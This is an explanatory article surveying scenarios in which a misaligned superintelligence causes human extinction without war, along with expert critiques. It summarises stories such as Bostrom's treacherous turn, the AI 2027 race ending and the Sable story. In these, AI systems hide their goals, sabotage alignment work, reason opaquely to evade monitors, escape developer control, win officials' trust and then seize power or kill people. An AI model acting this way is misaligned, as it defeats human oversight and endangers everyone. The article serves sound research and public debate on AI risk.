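# Could a Superintelligence Cause Human Extinction Without a War? Scenarios, Assumptions and Expert Critiques

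## What "extinction without conflict" means

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that machines more capable than people end the human species. Hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have warned of this risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a short statement on the importance of reducing it, and the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited researchers in the field. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, observe that many people respond to such warnings by asking, "But how?" In some of the scenarios that researchers give in answer, everyone dies without much of a fight, unlike in films, where soldiers go to war with robots.

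"Doom", the usual word for the outcome, has no fixed meaning. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, some people who quote a probability of doom mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. An argument for one of these outcomes may not support the others.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

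A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science, planning and persuasion. This definition leaves open how much the system can do in the world. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual October preprint that gives no probabilities, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that cognitive ability does not automatically bring physical, economic or political power. A system gets such power through tools, networks, resources, or people who act on its output. They also doubt that serious harm requires superintelligence, since a narrower system in a critical position could do great damage, but they concede that this does not show that a moderately capable system could end the species.

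A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers intended in ways that affect its actions. Developers cannot fully predict or control what a system will learn in training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training goes wrong. One is goal misspecification, where developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure involves hatred or consciousness, and the arguments that AI could cause extinction do not assume either.

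Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting it, which is that systems with goals at odds with human interests may prefer a world they fully control. But humans could survive a takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who describes the defeat of humanity as a state in which "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Only the first is extinction, so anyone estimating extinction risk needs a separate figure for the conditional probability of extinction, meaning its probability given that a takeover has happened.

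"Loss of control" is related to takeover but is a looser term. The 2026 safety report uses it only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, and that they range from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes even extensive discussions of the subject for often failing to define control. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because AI disrupts the things they depend on.

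### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three extreme outcomes. Extinction means that no living human remains, so a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. Civilizational collapse means that some people survive but large-scale institutions and industry are lost. They count collapse as existential only if the survivors can never restore enough capacity for a viable future. Disempowerment means that humans live on, possibly in large numbers and in comfort, but permanently lose influence over their future.

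Chin and colleagues summarise three ways disempowerment can happen, as distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems may exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they need (incapacitation), or become the main force deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). None of these necessarily involves anyone dying.

Evidence for one endpoint rarely carries over to another. If an AI system shut down electricity grids across a continent for a year, that would be strong evidence about the fragility of industrial society but much weaker evidence about extinction, because human populations are scattered and some depend on infrastructure far less than others. An argument that collapse would lead to extinction needs a further mechanism that reaches the survivors. Likewise, a government that lets software make its decisions may be on the way to disempowerment,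 but its citizens are alive and may still be able to reverse the arrangement.

A little probability makes the point exact. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. Write Q for the probability of avoiding all three given C. Sienicki and Sienicki then split the total risk into two branches:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

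The second branch covers outcomes with no acute disaster, such as slow and permanent disempowerment. The same formula works for extinction alone, but with a different Q. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and, if it happens, a 90% chance of avoiding all three endpoints and a 99% chance of avoiding extinction. The first branch then contributes 2% to the risk of an existential outcome and 0.2% to the risk of extinction. Two people who agree on these inputs could still quote figures for "doom" that differ by a factor of ten, depending on which outcome they mean.

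Some researchers define extinction strictly. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team counted only a complete wipeout of the species. They studied whether an AI could succeed in causing one and did not consider whether it would try.

### Three forms without a fight

"Without conflict" means that there is no contest in which people organise, resist and might win, though there may still be violence. Three kinds of scenario fit this definition.

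The most abrupt scenario is a covert strike, prepared in secret to kill or disable everyone before anyone can respond. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the argument for secrecy, which is that a system smarter than people has an incentive to hide its true objective until they can no longer interfere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system's behaviour changes once it has enough power to prevail despite resistance, and that it may then act in many domains at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares this to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule only six months after the governing coalition had raised its vote to 44 percent. The coup supports the claim that power can change hands with little warning, but not the claim that everyone could die, since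 a junta needs a population to govern.

In by-product extinction, humans die out as a side effect of an AI's other activity, such as industry that ruins the environment people need to survive. The AI neither attacks people nor aims to kill them. They would die as fish do when a dam dries out a river.

Gradual displacement is slower still. AI systems take over work, then income, then political decisions, until people no longer have a secure claim on land and food. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats such accounts as a new class of scenario, distinct from the sudden takeovers in older literature. This displacement can happen without anyone plotting it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains what the literature calls passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to machines because of competitive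 pressure and because they trust the results. In the best-known version, by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences as their incentives change.

Displacement alone ends in disempowerment. It leads to extinction only if people who have lost their influence then lose the means to live, and at that point it can merge with the by-product form. The by-product form differs in that industry may ruin people's habitat while they still hold power.

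"Extinction without conflict" excludes war between states, including a war that AI helps to start or escalate, and open war between humans and machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise lists geopolitical instability, misuse by malicious actors and extinction from misaligned superintelligence as separate dangers. Misuse raises the question of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it. A superintelligence acting on its own goals is a different problem, although some of the physical obstacles are the same.

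### The forms in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios by intent. A case is unintentional if nobody meant to kill. Otherwise, they classify it by whether the intent lay with states, other institutions, individuals or an AI. Every case fits at least one of these five categories, and a case that fits several goes into the first that matches. They illustrate each category with a story, which they present as a possibility, not a forecast.

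| Who intends to kill | The illustrative story | Fighting in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy displaces people and farmland | Brief violent protests |
| States | Automated defence policies set off a chain of counterattacks | Global all-out war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies and governments turn on each other | Many civil wars at once |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations | The attacks and the conflicts that follow |
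| An AI | Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots | A major global war, then an unopposed extermination |

In the last row's story, the two systems announce themselves to the world, part of humanity sides with them, and a large portion of humanity dies in battle. The systems then privately build an economy that does not need people and kill the survivors, who have not noticed. This last step resembles a covert strike, but against a population that has already lost a war. The unintentional story comes closer to extinction without conflict. Some people try to retake political power by force, and the machines quickly kill them, but the attempt is hopeless from the start and most of the remaining deaths come from starvation and other side effects.

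So intent and conflict are separate dimensions. A covert strike belongs in the fifth category, even though that category's example is a war, while by-product extinction and most displacement scenarios belong in the first. Critch and Tsimerman also count a case as intentional if the killer means to destroy only some people but kills nearly everyone. Their word "omnicide" covers the killing of all *or almost all* humans, a weaker condition than extinction. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which is one way a long displacement might end.

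### What every scenario needs

Several authors have listed the conditions for catastrophe, for different purposes. The safety report lists three for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. Vermeer's RAND team lists four for deliberate extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which a hazard arises and spreads, intervention fails, and humanity fails to survive or recover, and they ask for separate evidence for each link. Combining these accounts gives six steps to extinction without conflict.

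1. There has to be a capable system. For a strike, that means one able to plan over long periods, deceive, and solve hard technical problems. Displacement can run on many systems, each merely better and cheaper than a human worker.

2. The system needs a goal that leads to the harm. Only the strike requires an aim to kill or disable people. An aim that is indifferent to them is enough for the by-product form.

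3. The goal has to connect with physical means: factories, laboratories, robots, or people who carry out instructions. Some writers suppose that a superintelligence would invent its own means, such as molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

4. Nobody stops it. A strike depends on concealment until the last moment. The other two forms can proceed in full view, provided that people are unable to resist, unwilling to, or too divided.

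5. The harm has to reach every population, including isolated communities and people who see it coming and hide. This is the step that separates extinction from the worst disaster in history.

6. Something has to keep operating afterwards. Survivors of a first blow may require further action, and an AI with long-term goals would defeat them by destroying the workers who maintain its power supply. Hence the importance of machine self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to supply their own power, chips, repairs and robots with no human labour. A reckless or mistaken system might act without it, but would then have to reach everyone before it failed.

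Each required step lowers the probability of the whole scenario, but the steps are not independent. A system able to solve the science would probably also be better at hiding its work, so multiplying six separate guesses could give too low a figure. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

Researchers hold roughly four views on these steps. Some think a superintelligence would strike once, in secret, and succeed. Others expect people to die as a by-product of machine industry, or expect an AI to spare some of them. A third group, which includes the RAND team, thinks that killing every human would be extremely hard even for a very capable adversary. A fourth group rejects the premises about superintelligence and its goals as unproven. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact: whether intelligence can replace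 slow physical experiments, whether a disease could reach every human population, whether machines could keep running without people, and whether people would notice the preparations and respond.

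## The case that a superintelligence would strike once, in secret

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone before anyone could fight back. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. They set out the view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares repeats the conclusion in a September 2026 essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writing that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die.

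Half of the case is about why training would probably leave developers with a misaligned system. The other half is about what such a system would do. The argument is that it would have reason to remove people and would avoid any fight it might lose, so people would see no attack until it had succeeded.

### The motive

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky assumes readers already accept two ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The first, "orthogonality", is that a system of any intelligence can have almost any final goal, so becoming smarter does not make it care about people. The second, "instrumental convergence", is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. More resources usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that is, and it will achieve little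 after somebody switches it off.

People threaten a misaligned system because they can shut it down or retrain it, and because they can build another superintelligence with different goals, which would be a far more dangerous rival than they are. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer has the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He says this to explain why people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, but it also suggests that the first misaligned system can expect competitors if it leaves human science and industry intact.

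A superintelligence could prevent this without killing anyone, by seizing the world's advanced chips or keeping people under permanent guard. The argument that it would kill people anyway is that guarding eight billion of them would take resources indefinitely, while a successful attack would remove the danger for good. A system with no concern for people would have no reason to prefer guarding them.

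The system's motive to kill people in self-defence weakens as it grows stronger. While people can switch it off, they are a serious danger to it, but it still needs them. Once machines run the whole economy and nobody could resist them, people pose little danger. The argument then needs another reason for the system to kill them, such as a use for the land they live on.

### The reason for secrecy

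A misaligned system has an incentive to hide its aims as long as people can still shut it down, so it would behave just as an aligned one would. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this in two phases. During the "covert preparation phase", the system develops a plan for its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers. The "overt implementation phase" begins once it is capable enough that it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom calls the change a "treacherous turn". If he is right, developers can learn little from a weak system's years of good behaviour about what it will do when it is strong.

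Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) work through the same idea month by month in *AI 2027*. Their scenario follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, which they considered more likely, the company does not slow down. By December 2027 its newest model, Agent-5, could plausibly launch a coup, but it does not try because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it gives excellent advice and trades favours, and officials grant it more and more authority.

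OpenBrain's models stay with their developer, although many people imagine that a misaligned AI would try to escape as soon as it could. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, explains why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast. The leading companies own most of the suitable chips, so an escaped copy would fall behind the systems still inside them. The further it spread, the more likely people would be to notice it and rally against it. A system that stays and keeps its developer's trust can end up making the company's decisions, and later the government's. Lifland thinks escape makes most sense for a system that cannot shape its successor's goals, since it will lose its position either way.

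People do get warnings in this story. An older model finds that Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

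So the system in AI 2027 hides its intentions, though imperfectly, but not its power. By 2029 everyone in the story knows that the machines could overwhelm humanity if they turned on it, and each week without treachery makes people more trusting. A covert strike is therefore possible even if there is some evidence of the system's intentions, as long as that evidence stays ambiguous enough that nobody in charge will accept the consequences of acting on it.

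### How long to wait

Long preparation makes sense only if discovery is unlikely. Suppose an attack today would have an 80% chance of success, and another year of preparation would raise this to 99%. If the chance that people discover and stop the system during that year is 2%, waiting gives an overall chance of 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, and the system does better to wait. If the chance of discovery is 20%, waiting gives 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%, and it does slightly better to strike at once. A system that expects discovery, or a rival, therefore has to attack sooner, when the attack is more likely to fail.

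Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a very low risk of discovery. Their AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 but does not kill people until mid-2030. Asked in an interview why it waits so long, Lifland replies that it loses little by waiting, because people have no realistic chance of taking back control, and gains an industrial base that can run without them. He considers the few galaxies that move out of reach with each year of delay too small a fraction of the available resources to matter, though some people argue that this loss would make an AI hurry. He also admits that he and his co-authors did not think much about the exact timing.

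IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* takes the argument for patience much further. A digital system does not die of old age, so it could plan over periods that people hardly consider. But during those decades people might learn to inspect such systems properly, or build others. Yudkowsky guesses that a lone superintelligence would have about two years before a competitor appeared. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese systems solve the problem of competition by making a deal. They design a common successor, Consensus-1, that serves the misaligned goals of both, and they present it to their governments as a peace agreement.

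### Five versions of the story

The earliest of the well-known scenarios is in a chapter on AI and global risk that Yudkowsky (2007) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. In it, a system that has just become far smarter than people needs a faster way to act on the world than human industry, so it turns to molecular nanotechnology. It designs simple molecular machines, gets one person to help make the first of them through payment or deception, and uses those to build better ones. Yudkowsky imagines this taking about a week. The system could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, which would be fatal to humanity unless those goals included preserving people.

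Bostrom reproduces this scenario as an illustration, but his own account is less specific. In it, the overt phase might open with a strike that eliminates people, along with any automated systems that could resist, using a weapon the AI had developed and put in place beforehand. He does not specify the type of weapon. He also allows for a version with no strike, in which the AI starts to build on a huge scale and people die because they lose their habitat.

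*AGI Ruin* describes the most completely covert strike. Yudkowsky again starts with molecular machines and one helper who does not know that an AI is involved. This time the machines copy themselves, spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and act on a timer. He writes that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as if everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Killing everyone at once would leave no survivors to organise a response. Because the machines run on sunlight and air, the AI would not need human workers afterwards.

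Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins in the near future, when a company named Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems. While working on them, Sable forms plans of its own, and it later gets copies of itself out of the company's control. It acquires money and human helpers, and eventually causes a pandemic. The disease comes in several waves and leaves many people alive, because Sable still needs them. The survivors rely more and more on AI for treatment and to replace lost workers. They die after Sable has become much more capable and no longer needs them.

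Sable has some abilities that existing systems lack. For example, it reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of ordinary language, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a document from AI in Context, which made a video version. This makes the secrecy much easier to believe, because overseers would have some chance of spotting a plot in reasoning they could read in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same assumption in their scenario, where Agent-4 thinks in a "neuralese" that even the AI system monitoring it cannot follow.

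The AI 2027 version takes longest and needs the most people. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones, where Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart direct human workers in every detail of building factories. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 begins expanding into areas where people live. The remaining people are too much of an impediment, so it releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

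| Text | Physical means | Human labour | Preparation | When people die | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | Molecular nanotechnology | One paid or deceived helper | About a week | Once the machines start rearranging matter | Intelligence can design working molecular machines almost without experiments |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | An unspecified weapon, or construction on a huge scale | Unspecified | Unspecified | At the start of the overt phase, or later through loss of habitat | The AI has no equals and people have no effective safeguards |
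| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Self-copying molecular machines | One unwitting helper | Unspecified | All at the same moment | Such machines are possible, and nobody notices them spreading |
| The Sable story (2025) | A pandemic, then more advanced technology | Helpers at first, then the surviving workforce | Continues through several waves of disease | In stages | Copies run undetected, and survivors turn to AI for help |
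| AI 2027, race ending (2025) | Robots and biological weapons | Large numbers of construction workers, until robots replace them | About two and a half years after superintelligence | Most within hours, in mid-2030 | Governments go on trusting the AI after the warnings |

The two stories from 2025 depend less on unproven technology and more on how people behave than Yudkowsky's earlier ones do. An AI that prepares in a week gives people almost no time to notice the preparations, but it has to solve some extremely hard engineering problems on the first attempt. If it takes years, it can use more familiar factories, robots and laboratories, but thousands of people work on the preparations and governments have to keep approving them.

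The motive also changes. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, people have no power to stop it, and it kills them to clear land for factories and solar panels. This is closer to the motive in by-product extinction, although the method is still a covert strike.

### Lower bounds and chess

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would follow any of these plots. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, but a few such choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. If a story contains ten independent choices, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is below 3%. They maintain that the outcome can still be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same outcome.

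Chess is usually used to illustrate how we could predict that a superintelligence would win without knowing its method. A beginner playing a world champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to say how. A beginner who could foresee the champion's moves would be playing at the champion's level. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that once the AI in their story becomes more capable than the best humans in most fields, guessing its strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They continued the story anyway, because stopping there and simply declaring the AI the winner would have lost much of the story's value. Bostrom also thinks we can draw conclusions about the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt".

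*AGI Ruin* makes a separate argument. In it, Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone, meaning that it is a minimum estimate of what such a system could do. If a human can think of one plan that would work, a much smarter system could use that plan or find a better one. So the argument is not weakened by the objection that an AI would probably do something else.

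AI 2027 treats persuasion in a similar way. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and AI 2027 says the story would hold together even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario does not claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, though stronger persuasion would make the AI's task easier.

### How much the reply proves

The reply does address the common objection that the Sable story is unlikely, or that one step in it would fail. Even if that were shown, it would not follow that people would survive. If an AI had twenty independent ways to cause extinction, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

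That figure depends on the routes being independent, and they may not be. Every covert strike needs a way to turn computation into lethal force worldwide without people blocking it. If there is only a 30% chance that such a way exists, the probability of extinction by covert strike cannot exceed 30%, and adding a sixth scenario with the same requirement would not raise that limit.

A more specific weakness of the lower-bound argument is that it depends on there being at least one plan that would work. Yudkowsky points to detailed studies of what nanotechnology should be able to do, and he regards the limits they describe as physically attainable. But nobody has built the kind of machines he describes. If they are impossible, or would take decades of experiments to develop, his example sets no lower bound. Another plan might still work, but that would need a separate argument.

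Yudkowsky has some evidence that sceptics set the limits too low. He says critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. They ask this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts such shapes. He also cites DeepMind's AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. These are good reasons not to treat human ability as a ceiling, but they are weaker evidence about engineering, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play as many games as it likes. Yudkowsky himself says that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned from other problems. Whether it could do so depends on how far intelligence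 can replace experiments, which can't be judged from success at board games.

Chess also differs from the real case because both players start with the same pieces. A world champion with only a king could not checkmate anyone, because skill cannot make up for a large enough disadvantage in material. A new AI system starts with no factories or army, and it runs on hardware that people own. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is why it would prepare in secret, gathering physical power before anyone knew there was a conflict. That is a reasonable answer, but the outcome then depends on whether the AI can gather that power without people stopping it, which superior intelligence alone does not guarantee.

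The chess analogy also fits takeover better than extinction. Checkmate can end a game while the loser still has many pieces on the board, but extinction would require that no one survive.

We know that the chess champion will win partly because people have played many games and recorded the results, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. A reviewer for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed. Bostrom limits his own version of the argument to a superintelligence that has no intellectual equals and faces no effective safety measures that people arranged in advance.

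Finally, the AI may also have only one chance. Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system kills everyone and leaves nobody to learn from it. Similarly, a system planning a secret strike cannot rehearse a worldwide attack on real people without giving itself away, and if the attack fails, the survivors will know it is a threat. It might compensate with better theory and simulations, or with tests of separate parts that look harmless. It could also wait, as Consensus-1 does, until it has so much power that a mistake would hardly matter, but that takes time and a great deal of visible industry.

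### The authors in 2026

Soares has not softened his position. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports on an October 2026 interview in which he put the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50%, which the article describes as his personal estimate. He outlined the same danger as the book: a capable system develops goals that conflict with ours, evades oversight, and acquires the resources to operate independently. He also said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable", and called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. This fits the book's title, which says that everyone dies if someone builds it.

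The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed more. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2028. In the August 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland says Kokotajlo's median is 2030, although Kokotajlo still thought there was about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's own median was 2035, and he expected to move it slightly earlier. The group revises its dates regularly, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reminded readers that it had said it would update "in both directions". Later dates do not affect the argument that a superintelligence would strike in secret, but they give people more time to prepare.

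Lifland also acknowledges that the AI's goals are uncertain. He and his co-authors made themselves choose one specific set of goals for the story, and he recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He would like good forecasts of AI systems' goals but thinks they would be very hard to make.

Lifland's most important qualification is that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%. He says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote a story in which it does. He still thinks that in the race ending people have lost control for good by the end of 2027, but he doubts that the AI would then kill everyone. He argues that keeping people alive would slow the AI's industry only a little, so even a very slight concern for them might be enough to save them.

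## The case that people die as a by-product, and the case that some are spared

Lifland's doubt about the ending of AI 2027 applies to any scenario in which an AI has already taken over. Soares thinks people would still die, because an indifferent AI would consume or destroy the things that keep them alive. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researchers who also take the danger of takeover seriously, are closer to Lifland's view and give numerical estimates of how much an AI would give up by sparing people.

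### Industry that ruins the planet

Soares makes the by-product argument in an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks an AI indifferent to people and all other sentient life would not leave them alone, and he quotes Yudkowsky to explain why: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

The argument assumes that more energy and material would always help the AI achieve its goal a little better. Such an AI would keep building power stations, factories and computers as long as each new one helped, and would have no reason to stop when people started to die. Its chemical plants could poison the air and water without harming its machines, and its solar panels could cover the fields that feed people.

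Heat sets a limit too, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about one six-thousandth as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun, so its waste heat hardly affects the global climate. If industry grew 600 times larger and ran on nuclear power, it would add about a tenth to the heat the planet has to shed. That would warm Earth by roughly 6°C, before counting melting ice or extra water vapour. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat than nuclear plants but take up far more land.

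An AI could mine asteroids, since space contains far more energy and material than Earth does. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use Earth's living matter as well, provided it got more energy out than it spent collecting it. He recalls that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy that the same area receives from a day's sunlight, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. A small head start might let the AI reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away.

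An AI could also kill people as a by-product of collecting the Sun's energy. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm or shell of collectors that captures most of a star's light, Earth would freeze. Christiano, who disputes much of the essay in the comments below it, thinks a climate wrecked by rapid industrial growth is more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere.

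Some people object that humans are much more powerful than cows and haven't exterminated them. Soares replies that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and many of those left are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that could rearrange matter at will could turn people into better workers or trading partners, so it would have no economic reason to keep them as they are.

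But the horses also show that a species can survive after it stops being useful if a stronger species likes it a little. Soares accepts this, but he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He doesn't defend that view at length in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he repeats in the comments that the essay only covers an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

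There is little disagreement on that narrower claim. Greenblatt also thinks that everyone would die if an AI had all the power and neither cared about people nor had any outside incentive to keep them alive, but he disputes how likely such complete indifference is.

### Machine firms and farmland

People could also lose their land and food without any AI seizing power. Critch and Tsimerman begin their story of unintentional extinction with language models that handle business correspondence, followed by humanoid robots that do laundry, accounts and deliveries. People come to think of the robots as friends, and by 2028 or 2029 they debate whether robots have moral rights. More and more jurisdictions grant some robots legal rights like those of humans. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators.

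Robots then become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and humans become a minority of voters. In region after region, farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops. Food supplies shrink and pollution rises in some places, and most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

For example, suppose a hectare of wheat earns $1,500 a year, and machine firms would pay $15,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A landowner who wants the most money will rent to the machine firms unless people will pay ten times as much for wheat. People with large incomes could pay that, but those who have lost their wages, own nothing and receive no benefits would starve, even though nobody in the market wanted to harm them.

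The outcome therefore depends on who gets the machines' earnings. If people owned the robots, their dividends could pay for very expensive food, and a government could tax the robots to feed everyone else. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, this protection is gone because robots own what they earn and only a tiny fraction of people still own robots. A law against machines owning property would stop this scenario early on, but a company run entirely by AI could still buy up land on behalf of shareholders who no longer understand or control what it does.

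*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account that doesn't depend on robots having rights. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore human wishes for long. This need for human labour gives people implicit control over institutions, in addition to the explicit control they have through voting and consumer choice. AI can weaken both kinds of control as it replaces human work and thought.

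Each loss makes the next more likely. Companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that favour it, and a state that collects its taxes from machines has less to fear from citizens who object. Making every AI do what its operator wants would not solve this, because most operators are companies or governments. A manager who keeps people in charge out of principle may lose business to a competitor who doesn't.

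Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people control a shrinking share of the world but may still live well, perhaps better than today. In the absolute form, they can no longer meet their basic needs, because more productive users outcompete them for land and energy. Only the absolute form leads towards extinction, which the paper treats as a plausible end of the process.

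Other writers make a stronger claim. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that humans are unlikely to survive this condition for long. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, regards the two risks as basically one issue and says that they happen together in likely scenarios. Her view is plausible if wages are people's only claim on resources, but many people already live on pensions, rents, savings or a relative's income. The loss of all jobs would be fatal only if those claims failed too.

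### Where displacement stops short of extinction

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power may pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. It finds little reason to think that these people would lose power as well, unless their AI systems were misaligned. The leaders of a dominant country or company would have obedient systems to advise them and a strong incentive to protect their position. This extreme concentration of human power might be terrible, but the people at the top would be alive and would still decide what happened.

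A defender of the gradual account can reply that leaders may understand a trend and still be unable to stop it. Several AI companies say their technology is dangerous and build it anyway, because they expect their competitors to do so. Such competition is a good explanation of why leaders might hand over one decision after another, but a weaker explanation of why they would continue at the last stage, when industry threatens their own food and air. They would then share a very strong interest in stopping, and their AI systems could help them reach an agreement.

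Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI today include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

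These precedents are good evidence that people would resist, but not that they would succeed. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a state with an automated police force would have less to fear from a crowd. His point about differences between countries is a stronger objection to the extinction scenario. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. Extinction requires the same failure everywhere, so a single country that kept its farmland and could defend it would be enough to prevent it.

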